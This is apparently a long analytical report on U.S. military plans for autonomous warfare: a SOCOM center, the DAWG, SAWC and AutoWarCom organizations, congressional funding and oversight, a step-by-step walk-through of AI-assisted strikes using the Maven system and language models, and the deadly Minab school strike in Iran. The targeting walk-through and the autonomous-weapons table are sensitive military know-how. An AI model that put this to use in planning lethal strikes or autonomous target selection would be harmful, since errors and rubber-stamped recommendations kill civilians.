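SOCOM could probably set up a small center under a stopgap funding bill. The command's operating funds would continue at roughly last year's level and could pay a few dozen people, especially if SOCOM moved existing staff. The ban on new programs might apply, depending on how SOCOM described the center. A reorganized office would be less likely to count as a new program than one with its own contracts and equipment.

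A center that needed its own drones would have more difficulty. If it was counting on Drone Dominance for them, it had no new money in early December, and the House and Senate drafts would provide only a fraction of what DAWG requested. SOCOM could still borrow drones the military already owns or buy a few with its regular equipment money. That would be enough for experiments and training, but not for the huge numbers of drones the Pentagon wants.

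Klippenstein worries most about a center where analysts select targets with software that SOCOM already has. The delay therefore matters least for that kind of center, which could open even if Congress refused the entire $53.6 billion.

### Whether anyone in Congress would look

Klippenstein predicted that the center's budget item would pass without a hearing. By early December no full-year defense bill had passed, so the prediction was still unresolved.

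Congress held two hearings on SOCOM in 2026, one in the Senate within a week of Klippenstein's article and one in the House, where Rep. Jason Crow raised lethal autonomous drones. This is more attention to the subject than the prediction suggests. But neither hearing seems to have included any public discussion of the center, though members could have asked SOCOM's commander what it was for.

The lack of a hearing on the center alone would not be unusual, because the defense budget contains thousands of programs and members rarely devote a hearing to a small one unless it has gone badly wrong. Committee staff do much of the checking instead, by reading the justification books, questioning officials in private and writing instructions into reports and classified annexes. The public can't see most of this work, so it is hard to know whether anyone has asked about the center.

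Appropriators clearly examined the larger drone request, since both committees set amounts for DAWG far below what the Pentagon wanted. The Senate committee also added reporting requirements to its draft to get budget details sooner, after noting a "modest improvement" in how promptly the administration supplied them.

Klippenstein's concern is more convincing for the mandatory money. CSIS found that about 70 percent of the $350 billion would go to accounts that the Office of the Secretary of Defense manages for the whole department, with little public information about what the money would buy. This would give the secretary a lot of flexibility and make oversight harder.

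The Department of War requested $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", one and a half times SOCOM's entire research budget. The public explanation is that the money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and that the details are classified. Members of Congress with clearance can presumably find out more, but no one else can tell whether it pays for targeting people, defending networks or something else.

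## The new commands for autonomous warfare

While Congress argued over the drone money, the Pentagon went on announcing organizations to spend it. By the autumn of 2026 it had made five of them public besides the center, some with nearly the same name:

| Body | Made public | Answers to | Main job | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG | 2025 | Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Testing drones and matching them to commanders' needs | At work |
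| SAWC | April 21, 2026 | Southern Command | Using drones in Latin America and the Caribbean | Apparently still forming |
| Sub-unified command | April 29, 2026 | Not announced | Autonomous warfare, with few details | Unclear |
| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | July 1, 2026 | Deputy defense secretary | Directing the development and purchase of most drones | Created by memo |
| AutoWarCom | September 30, 2026 | Defense secretary | Combining drone purchases, training and operations | Planned for October 2027 |

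### From Replicator to DAWG

DAWG grew out of Replicator, a program that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, launched in 2023. Hicks wanted thousands of "attritable" drones (cheap enough to lose in battle) within two years, mainly for a possible war in the Pacific. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies, ran the program. It seems to have delivered only hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline, according to The Washington Times (2025), although the exact number is classified. Current and former officials told the paper that infighting at the Pentagon had sometimes slowed the work.

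In November 2025, the Pentagon said it had moved all of Replicator to DAWG, a new group within SOCOM. Hegseth chose Marine Lt. Gen. Francis Donovan, formerly SOCOM's vice commander, to direct it. Unlike Replicator, which DIU ran as a pilot program, DAWG was supposed to last. Defense One (2026) described a plan to buy drones and train people heavily for the first few years, then scale back to a level that keeps factories open without producing too many drones.

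The group's early work was mostly experimental. Adm. Samuel Paparo, who commands U.S. forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in December 2025 that the work involved simulations of future battles and live exercises with existing equipment at secure sites. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said DAWG was working on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate initiative, Drone Dominance, bought small ones for small units. Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025) reported both remarks. The 2027 budget request uses the name Drone Dominance for a broader program that also includes logistics and defenses against drones.

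By March 2026, DAWG had a new director. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), Marks told senators that DAWG's engineers and military operators worked side by side in the field, so that the people who would use a machine could immediately say what was wrong with it. He gave no figures for what the group had delivered. According to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026), Jay Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called DAWG a "pathfinder" and said the armed services would carry out many of the programs themselves. This supports the idea that DAWG would pass on much of its requested funding.

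It is unclear how far DAWG belongs to SOCOM. The Pentagon's November statement put it inside the command, and Inside Government Contracts described it the same way in May 2026. But in April, Anderson and Bradley said the Department of War led it and SOCOM provided forces, and the budget lists it under the Secretary of Defense. Both accounts could be true if SOCOM supplies the people while the Pentagon's leaders set their tasks and control the money. DAWG may also have moved after Donovan left. Either way, SOCOM has people with recent experience of autonomous weapons who could staff the center.

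### Southern Command's unit

Donovan went on to lead Southern Command (SOUTHCOM) and ordered the creation of SAWC there. SOUTHCOM (2026) announced that SAWC would work with partner countries on tasks such as disrupting drug cartels and "narcoterrorist" networks and responding to large natural disasters. Donovan called the region's varied terrain and conditions "an ideal setting in which to innovate", so SAWC is probably also a test bed for the rest of the military. DAWG would help SAWC find equipment and experts.

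DefenseScoop's *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess* (2026) expected SAWC's drones to support missions ranging from maritime patrol and humanitarian aid to strikes. U.S. forces in the region were already attacking boats they accused of carrying drugs, and reportedly killed three people in one attack that week. The legality of the campaign is disputed. SAWC has a clearer route to lethal operations than DAWG because it belongs to a command that runs them, but there seems to be no public evidence that it has carried out a strike. DefenseScoop asked when SAWC would reach full capacity, and a spokesperson gave no date but promised a "deliberate and phased approach".

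### The sub-unified command

On April 29, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare". The head of a combatant command can create a sub-unified command with the defense secretary's approval, without legislation. The military reserves this status for permanent, high-priority missions. JSOC and U.S. Forces Korea are both sub-unified commands. U.S. Forces Korea gives the Korean Peninsula its own commander and staff so that a headquarters in Hawaii doesn't have to manage it.

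The lawyers at Inside Government Contracts expected SOCOM to be the parent mainly because of DAWG. In their account, the Pentagon had put DAWG there because SOCOM could move quickly, work across the armed services and buy equipment flexibly. It made sense to keep DAWG and the new command together if the command was going to use what DAWG developed in operations. They thought Hegseth was less likely to mean SAWC, which serves one region, because the Pentagon was planning to use drones throughout the military. The argument is sensible but depends on DAWG being part of SOCOM, and SOCOM's own leaders had just described that relationship more loosely.

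DIU's *Autonomous Warfare*, a web page for vendors, refers to Hegseth's "recent creation" of the sub-unified command and presents DIU as its "commercial engine". But the Pentagon does not seem to have announced who leads the command or which larger command it belongs to. The plan for a sub-unified command probably grew into AutoWarCom, which would be a full combatant command.

### The portfolio manager for unmanned systems

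On June 29, Hegseth signed a memo that put one official in charge of developing, buying and fielding most of the military's unmanned systems, along with its defenses against enemy drones. The memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), covers small and medium-sized drones, unmanned boats, submarines and ground vehicles, and the software that lets machines operate in swarms. It leaves out the largest existing weapons programs.

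The manager can direct changes to the armed services' budget requests for drones, redirect money during the year, decide when a machine is ready for mass production and stop the military from fielding it. DAWG and the counter-drone group, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, came under the manager's direction, though their staff stayed where they were. The manager can also take charge of people working on drones elsewhere in the department, but this power "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". The manager could therefore influence which drones SOCOM gets but not its choice of targets.

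Two of the manager's less prominent powers could limit what outsiders learn about the center. The manager can classify information about unmanned systems, including the concepts for using them. The head of every part of the department must also coordinate with the manager before talking to Congress about designing, testing or buying these systems. If the center has its own drones, SOCOM would apparently have to consult the manager's office before answering a committee's questions about them.

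### AutoWarCom

Hegseth announced AutoWarCom on September 30 in a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. It would have a four-star commander and be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

Hegseth's case is mainly about speed. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) summarizes the problem as a weapons-buying system that can't keep up with the technology. In Ukraine, a drone that works well may be useless a few months later because the enemy has learned to jam it. Hegseth said the lesson of that war was that a military needs a system built to adapt, "not that one type of drone wins wars". The plan is to let operators, engineers and companies change machines together in short cycles, and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. Hegseth calls this "warfighting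 acquisition", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

To do this, AutoWarCom would need what Hegseth called "service-like authorities". Most combatant commands direct forces that the Army, Navy and other services have recruited, trained and equipped. A command with service-like authorities would do some of that work itself. SOCOM is the closest model, because it prepares its own forces and buys some of its own equipment. The Pentagon was still due to discuss AutoWarCom's exact powers with Congress in December.

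The armed services would take part through component commands, the parts of a joint command that each service supplies and runs. Hegseth said in October that every service would set one up (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The services are also creating career paths for robotics specialists, who would otherwise have to return to ordinary jobs to be promoted.

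The Army had started reorganizing for autonomous warfare the day after the Quantico speech. In a memo that Demarest (2026) obtained for *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. He also wanted one official to take charge of buying autonomous machines, and at least six parts of the Army, including aviation and armor, to design units around them. The priorities for the year included autonomous artillery, resupply boats, and surveillance and targeting. The new command seems the most likely candidate for the Army's component of AutoWarCom.

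A team called Project Agincourt is doing the preparatory work for AutoWarCom. Hegseth named it after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, much as cheap drones might defeat expensive weapons. Its chief executive is Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running DIU. West oversaw SOCOM as a civilian official from 2017 to 2019. The chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer. Both report directly to Hegseth.

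*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Strasiser's last job was leading the development of unmanned boats, aircraft and container-based systems at Naval Special Warfare Development Group, the official name of SEAL Team 6. The unit is known for hunting individuals, and Strasiser is now helping to design AutoWarCom. This is probably the best public evidence of a link between the new commands and the kind of work Klippenstein describes. It is indirect, because SEAL Team 6 also rescues hostages and scouts coastlines, and the purpose of the machines is not public.

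On November 30, West and Strasiser sent Pentagon leaders and combatant commanders a one-page memo with a timetable:

- **By December 4, 2026:** send guidance to the joint force and instruct the services on robotics careers.
- **By December 31, 2026:** talk to Congress about acquisition powers and service-like authorities.
- **By January 7, 2027:** send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander.
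- **By October 1, 2027:** reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can carry out a basic version of its mission.

The memo also gives AutoWarCom's approved mission, which is to work with industry to build cheap unmanned forces in large numbers and keep them supplied, while "winning the cost exchange". That means its weapons should cost less than the ones they destroy or force the enemy to use. This is a mission for a war against another army. Cost matters much less in an operation against one militant leader, for which the United States has often used expensive aircraft and missiles.

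### What needs a law

Hegseth created the portfolio manager and Project Agincourt without new legislation, and the Army ordered its new command by memo. AutoWarCom would be harder to create. Existing law lets the president establish combatant commands, and Trump cited that law in 2018 when he ordered the creation of Space Command, so Vincent's report that a new combatant command needs authorization in statute may be too strict. AutoWarCom's special powers more clearly require action by Congress. SOCOM's authority to buy equipment, for example, comes from a statute written for SOCOM.

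Congress would also have to provide money. According to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026), the start-up funds depend on the stalled reconciliation bill. The Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, so a nominee whose name was sent to Trump on January 7 would not take command that day.

The Senate's version of the NDAA could provide much of the legal basis. Section 917, which senators drafted months before Hegseth's speech, would permit the Pentagon to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, or RASCOM. The command could test weapons under special rules and would have limited powers to buy them, including directly from the commercial market, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Sen. Tim Kaine, a Democrat who opposed the bill, supported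 this section because it was "permissive, not mandatory" and left room to work out the details with the Pentagon. The provision would take effect only if it survived negotiations with the House.

West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could presumably give AutoWarCom some of the powers that the portfolio manager now has, or start it as a sub-unified command under an existing headquarters. But a defense secretary can't delegate powers that Congress has never granted, or spend money it has not provided. AutoWarCom might therefore open on schedule with a commander and a small staff but little ability to buy drones. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expected the process to be long for all the initiatives Hegseth had announced, even those with support from both parties.

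### The dispute over a separate command

Most of the public criticism dates from the summer and concerns RASCOM, but AutoWarCom would be similar enough that nearly all of it applies.

The Air & Space Forces Association, which advocates for the Air Force and Space Force, objected that a separate command would split drones from the crewed aircraft and ships that fight beside them. Its leaders argued in a letter to the Senate committee, excerpted in AFA (2026), that engineers developing unmanned aircraft should work with those developing other aircraft. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general at the association's research institute, said that a regional commander responsible for a war might lose time negotiating with another headquarters for the drones to fight it.

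The Senate text partly addresses Deptula's objection, because RASCOM would employ its systems "through other combatant commands". Regional commanders would presumably still direct the fighting, as they usually do with special operations forces. But the association quoted the same passage as a reason for alarm, because RASCOM would have authority over "all functions" of these machines. The association is also partly defending the Air Force's influence over aircraft, and Deptula's institute receives money from weapons contractors. These interests might explain why the association and Deptula gave little weight to the benefits of joint purchasing, though the coordination problem is still real.

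Others object to building a four-star command around a tool. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, expects many robots to become part of a soldier's personal equipment, like a rifle or a radio. He would rather give the machines to the lowest-level units, as Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* reported.

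Supporters reply that the services will not adopt the machines fast enough without a push. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, pointed in *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare* to unmanned vessels that had attacked targets, gathered intelligence and cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz. He wants each service to have an office inside RASCOM so that all of them get the latest systems. A committee staffer told Defense One that RASCOM would pass the work of preparing unmanned forces to the services "sometime in the future". If that happened, it would meet much of Carr's objection.

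Critics of Pentagon bureaucracy doubt that it would. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warned of "entrenched interests" that would want to keep the command going. Justin Logan of the libertarian Cato Institute predicted that it would act as a "sales team" for robots, pushing for more whether or not the military needed them. The plan is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's wish to cut the number of four-star generals by 20 percent, and with a proposal the Pentagon floated in December 2025 to reduce the combatant commands from 11 to eight.

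Marks offered the best foreign example in favor. Russia's Rubicon unit buys its own drones, trains its own operators and develops its own tactics outside the army's normal structure. According to Marks, who relied on open-source reporting, it has used drones in Ukraine to hunt artillery and supplies behind the front line, with devastating effect. Rubicon's record suggests that putting buyers, trainers and operators in one organization helps, but it is much weaker evidence for a four-star headquarters because Rubicon is one specialized unit in one war. Marks also had an interest in the conclusion, as the head of a group that works in a similar way.

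In June, The Washington Times (2026) reported that critics of the current system considered drone programs too scattered. That argument weakened somewhat a few weeks later, when Hegseth created the portfolio manager, a single official who can set common standards and direct most of the buying. The manager can't command units or run operations, so AutoWarCom's supporters have a better case on trained people and tactics than on procurement. It's also unclear how the manager and AutoWarCom would divide the buying.

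### Where the center might fit

The simplest possibility is that the center remains part of SOCOM. AutoWarCom is not due to begin work until October 2027, and SOCOM could open a small center with its own people and money well before then. SOCOM would also have a reason to keep the center afterwards, because special operations forces would want to test and adapt their specialized equipment without revealing secret missions to a much larger headquarters.

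The center could also become a special operations component of AutoWarCom. Hegseth promised component commands from the armed services, which do not include SOCOM, but SOCOM already provides forces to DAWG under an arrangement that AutoWarCom could copy. The center would share what special operations forces had learned, and in return it could use drones that AutoWarCom bought.

AutoWarCom could instead absorb the center. If the center is mainly a school or a test unit, it would duplicate work that AutoWarCom is supposed to do for the whole military, and West and Strasiser might see little reason to keep both. Absorption is less likely if the center helps select targets for secret raids and strikes, because JSOC would want that work close to its own intelligence staff. Moving the center to AutoWarCom would therefore be mild evidence against Klippenstein's reading of it, and placing it beside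 JSOC would be evidence for that reading.

No public source seems to settle which of these will happen. Hegseth's June memo and Vincent's two reports on AutoWarCom do not mention the center, and apparently neither does Anderson and Bradley's statement to the Senate. For now, the center will most likely stay in SOCOM, if only because AutoWarCom does not yet have a commander, a budget or a law authorizing it. West and Strasiser planned to issue guidance by December 4 that might assign the center a place, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published that guidance.

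## How an AI-assisted strike works, step by step

Wherever the Pentagon puts the center, its effect on targeted killing would depend on which steps of a strike its software and machines took over. In an invented example, an American command is looking for a truck carrying a missile launcher in a valley full of ordinary trucks. A hunt for a person follows the same steps but relies more on phone signals, informants and daily habits than on shapes in a photograph.

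The command would probably use the Maven Smart System. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) traces the system to 2017, when the Pentagon began using AI to find objects in drone video. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, gives the example of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. The Marine colonel in charge wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack. Google, an early contractor, did not renew its contract, so the data company Palantir built the map. Every combatant command now has the system.

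### Finding a possible target

A strike begins with collecting data. Maven takes in about 179 feeds, including drone video, intercepted signals and some public sources, and puts them on one map. People decide where to point the sensors, so a missile launcher can stay hidden if nobody thinks to search the area around it. In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026), Joseph Votel, the retired general who led U.S. Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Software now helps a great deal with the volume of data, but it doesn't update old data, so the map can show a photograph from last week next to a label from ten years ago.

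Computer vision then searches the images for shapes like those in its training data and labels them, for example as a launcher or a fuel truck. An analyst looks at the picture and accepts or rejects the label. The software does badly when conditions differ from those in its training data. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms handled snow and tanks poorly, and the American team pressed cloud companies to retrain them overnight. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in 2024 Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. Maven can still be useful because it can search far more video than people can watch. In Afghanistan, Maven began to pick out people whom human screeners had missed.

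Next, someone has to turn the picture into coordinates. Software can calculate them from the camera's position and angle, and an analyst checks them against precise maps. The truck may drive away before a missile arrives, and even exact coordinates can be for the wrong building.

An officer then nominates the truck for the target list, with the evidence attached. Software assembles the file and ranks the truck against other candidates. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also help speed up this stage. According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Decoder, however, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war.

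The two accounts may differ mostly in wording. According to Manson, Americans who passed locations to Ukraine in 2022 chose a label that fell just outside the legal definition of a target. A point of interest that has coordinates and sits near the top of a ranked list is, in practice, a proposed target. An officer who trusts the ranking may never ask why an item is on the list.

### From the target list to the aftermath

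Planners match the target to a weapon. They need to know how hard the target is to destroy, whether it moves, which aircraft and missiles are close enough, and who lives nearby. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven helps with this choice too. For the truck, a small missile from a drone already overhead might be better than a cruise missile that needs an hour to arrive. A planner can reject the software's suggestion, but the planner and the software depend on the same file. If the file wrongly lists a nearby house as empty, the planner may choose too large a warhead.

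At the approval step, an officer with the necessary authority reviews the file, often with a military lawyer, and decides whether to attack. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate" human judgment here but does not specify how much time or evidence that requires. David Deptula, the retired general who criticized the plan for a separate robot command, told Schogol that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. That distinction reasonably describes who has authority, but it does not address cases where the officer has no time to use that authority. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers the time available for checking targets "exceedingly small".

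The release step is usually simple. A pilot, drone crew or ship's crew fires the missile, which steers to the coordinates or follows a target the crew has chosen. But with an autonomous loitering munition, approval comes before anyone has found a target, and the operator can't foresee everything that will enter the search area. If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator may be unable to call the munition back.

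In the last step, assessment, analysts compare images from before and after the strike to judge whether the missile destroyed the truck. Software can mark what has changed. Analysts should also look for dead civilians, but video from above shows a wrecked truck much more clearly than bodies under a collapsed roof. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, sees the biggest risk in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". If nobody does, a wrong label stays in the system for the next strike.

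### Which machines can select a target

Of the systems in the table, only some loitering munitions can already select and attack a target without a person:

| System | What it does | Can it select and attack without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Combines data, marks objects and recommends targets | No. People approve and fire |
| Adaptive Airborne Enterprise | Lets a large drone launch and control smaller ones | Not public |
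| Loitering munition with a video link | Circles until an operator picks a target | No |
| Loitering munition with autonomous target recognition | Searches an area for a type of target and attacks | Yes, within limits set before launch |
| Goalkeeper and Whiplash | Experimental armed drone and drone boat | Intended to, but not yet reliable |

The Adaptive Airborne Enterprise, SOCOM's own project, turns the MQ-9 Reaper into a flying base for smaller drones. A SOCOM testing center might work on this sort of system. SOCOM's 2027 research budget has no money for the Reaper, but SOFX's *SOCOM Triples MQ-9 Budget for Air-Launched Drone Swarms* (2026) reports a request of $75.8 million for the aircraft, up from $24.9 million. The money is presumably in the equipment budget.

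Nearly $48 million of it would buy 93 drones weighing up to 55 pounds, 10 weighing up to 1,320 pounds, 16 pods to carry them and five interfaces for people to direct them. Budget documents describe the small drones as surveillance machines. The larger ones have features that make them harder to detect, which SOFX takes as a sign that they might attack air defenses. In the invented valley, the small drones could find and follow the truck while the Reaper's crew decided whether to fire. But SOFX's account doesn't cover who or what would select targets, and the same hardware could support much more autonomy with different software.

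Goalkeeper is an aerial drone that the Navy's research office and others developed to defend ships and later adapted for attack. Whiplash is an armed jet ski with autonomous software. Manson reports that the United States tried early versions of both in Ukraine and that target recognition aboard such drones had not worked well. Engineers trained Maven's algorithms on images of Chinese warships, and the software sometimes recognized a destroyer. The effort then stalled because algorithms arrived late, each type of drone needed its own integration and companies preferred their own software. During a test, another autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode, overturned the boat towing it and headed toward the captain in the water.

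A target is easier to recognize when it looks and moves unlike anything civilian. Ukraine has developed interceptor drones that can identify and shoot down Russian attack drones by themselves, according to SOFX. A particular man in a crowd is far harder to identify than a drone in the sky, so the best public evidence for autonomous attack comes from a task very different from targeted killing.

### How rare targets produce false alarms

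Suppose the command screens 10,000 vehicles and 20 of them are launchers. These numbers, like the valley, are invented. The software finds 95 percent of the launchers, or 19, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,980 vehicles, or about 100. It therefore flags about 119 vehicles, of which only 16 percent are launchers. Both error rates seem low, but most flags are wrong because ordinary trucks far outnumber launchers.

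An analyst who spends five minutes on each flag needs about ten hours to check them all, while one who spends 20 seconds on each needs 40 minutes. In both cases, a commander could truthfully say that a person had checked every target. But suppose the careful analyst rejects 99 percent of the false flags and the hurried one rejects 80 percent. The careful analyst then passes one ordinary truck along as a target, and the hurried one passes along 20, slightly more than the number of launchers the software found.

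The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common real targets are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, 96 percent of the same software's flags would be right. Manson has heard a version of this argument for autonomous weapons at sea. In a war with China, civilian ships might have had time to leave a stretch of water, so an algorithm that could barely tell one ship from another might be good enough.

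Manhunts are at the other extreme. If software with the same error rates looked for one man among 100,000 people, it would flag about 1,000 wrong people. Special operations forces would normally narrow the search first, for example with an informant or a known phone, and look for several kinds of evidence that agree. The quick-click approval Klippenstein fears would be especially dangerous here because human reviewers would have so many false alarms to reject.

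### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States used this process on a large scale in the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The total reached 13,000 within a month. The first day's targets included Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so the campaign involved at least one targeted killing. O'Connor does not say what Maven contributed to that strike.

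Reviewers could spend longer than the 86-second average on each target because many people worked at once and planners had chosen many of the targets before the war. At five minutes per target, one person would need about 83 hours to check 1,000 targets, and 11 people could do it in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes four hours, the same list would need 500 people working that shift. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many people checked the list or how long they spent, so the pace is a reason to ask about the review but doesn't show that it was superficial.

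A second official figure, which is harder to interpret, comes from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said the military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The declaration was part of a lawsuit over a data center belonging to Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok model. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, reported that the administration defended the data center by citing its AI's role in the strikes.

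Stanley's figure probably covers a different period from Manson's or only some of the strikes. If it counted every strike from the start of the war, the pace must have fallen by two-thirds after the first day and then doubled for the total to reach the roughly 6,000 that Manson reports after ten days. Neither figure separates targets that software found from targets already on file that software only helped to process.

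The best public evidence that AI speeds up strikes concerns the preparation of target lists. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven cut some of this work from hours to minutes. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has claimed a larger gain, saying that AI reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. There seem to be no comparable public figures for accuracy in Iran.

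By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House and others that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Faster processing can't create more launchers to strike, and as real targets become rarer, a growing share of what the software flags will be false. Reviewers should therefore slow down late in a campaign, even if their tools allow them to go faster.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building is less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Livingstone, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. TRT World describes blue and pink walls and sports fields painted on the asphalt.

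Counts of the dead differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian authorities had earlier announced 168 deaths, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Egypt Independent cites state media for a count of 168 children and 14 adults, but 168 may be the total number of deaths rather than the number of children. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. The prosecutor's and the UN mission's counts are probably the most reliable, because they agree closely and include a breakdown of the victims. But AP (2026) noted in July that there was still no complete list of the dead.

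Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause. The New York Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, and that people had probably relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg's sources said military records still labeled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to The Washington Post (2026), the building was on an American target list, reportedly as a factory. The accounts differ on the label, but in all of them it was wrong before the war started.

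Intelligence officers should have caught the mistake. They are expected to check old Defense Intelligence Agency files against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may explain why the file was so old. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the people preparing the strike never saw the note because it was in a system that didn't connect to theirs.

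Senior officers may also have ignored warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence went unheeded for "expediency", although the target-development software contained alerts. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), citing the same reporting, adds that commanders did not want to delay the target lists and that the targets went onto a strike list shortly before the attack. The sources are anonymous, but their account is detailed and doesn't conflict with what other reporters found about the old data.

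The role of AI is the most disputed part. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion after speaking to former military officials and people who knew the campaign, who blamed the thousands of people who study satellite photographs and build target lists long before a war. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

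Bloomberg's later account is less favorable to the software. People involved in the internal review said Maven had recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the site. David Petraeus, another retired head of Central Command, believes a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise.

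These accounts can be reconciled. People created the wrong label and failed to update it. Maven then probably passed it on in a form that looked like a new recommendation, and staff under pressure to produce a long list accepted it. Palantir could be right that its software worked as designed, because a program can rank a file correctly by its own rules even when the information in it is false. On this evidence, AI was probably a contributing cause but not the original one.

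The missiles seem to have gone where the Americans aimed them, and locating, weapon guidance and release apparently all worked, so greater precision would not have saved anyone. The strike did not require an autonomous weapon. Until somebody asked what the building was, the records would probably have looked much like those of a successful strike.

The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In its view, the United States meant to hit that building and failed to do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission judged this to be recklessness, "beyond mere negligence", according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com. American officials did not respond to the mission's requests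 for information or a meeting, so it worked without their records.

The Pentagon has been slow to account for the strike in public. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. In May, Cooper told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June, President Trump said nobody had done it on purpose. He also said he had not read the Pentagon's report and didn't think the United States was responsible.

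Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Rep. Jason Crow, who had questioned SOCOM's commander about lethal drones, asked Hegseth for a release date. Bloomberg reported that month that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections were on November 3, and as of November 26 the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

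### Whether better data could spare civilians

Supporters of AI in targeting can cite Minab as a reason to use more of it. The evidence that the building was a school was on the internet, in satellite images and in an analyst's note. A program could compare every old target file with recent images, search for schools and hospitals within a few hundred yards, and retrieve notes from other systems. People tend to skip this tedious work when they have a thousand targets, but current software could do much of it in minutes. The Decoder describes closing such gaps between systems as something AI is supposed to do.

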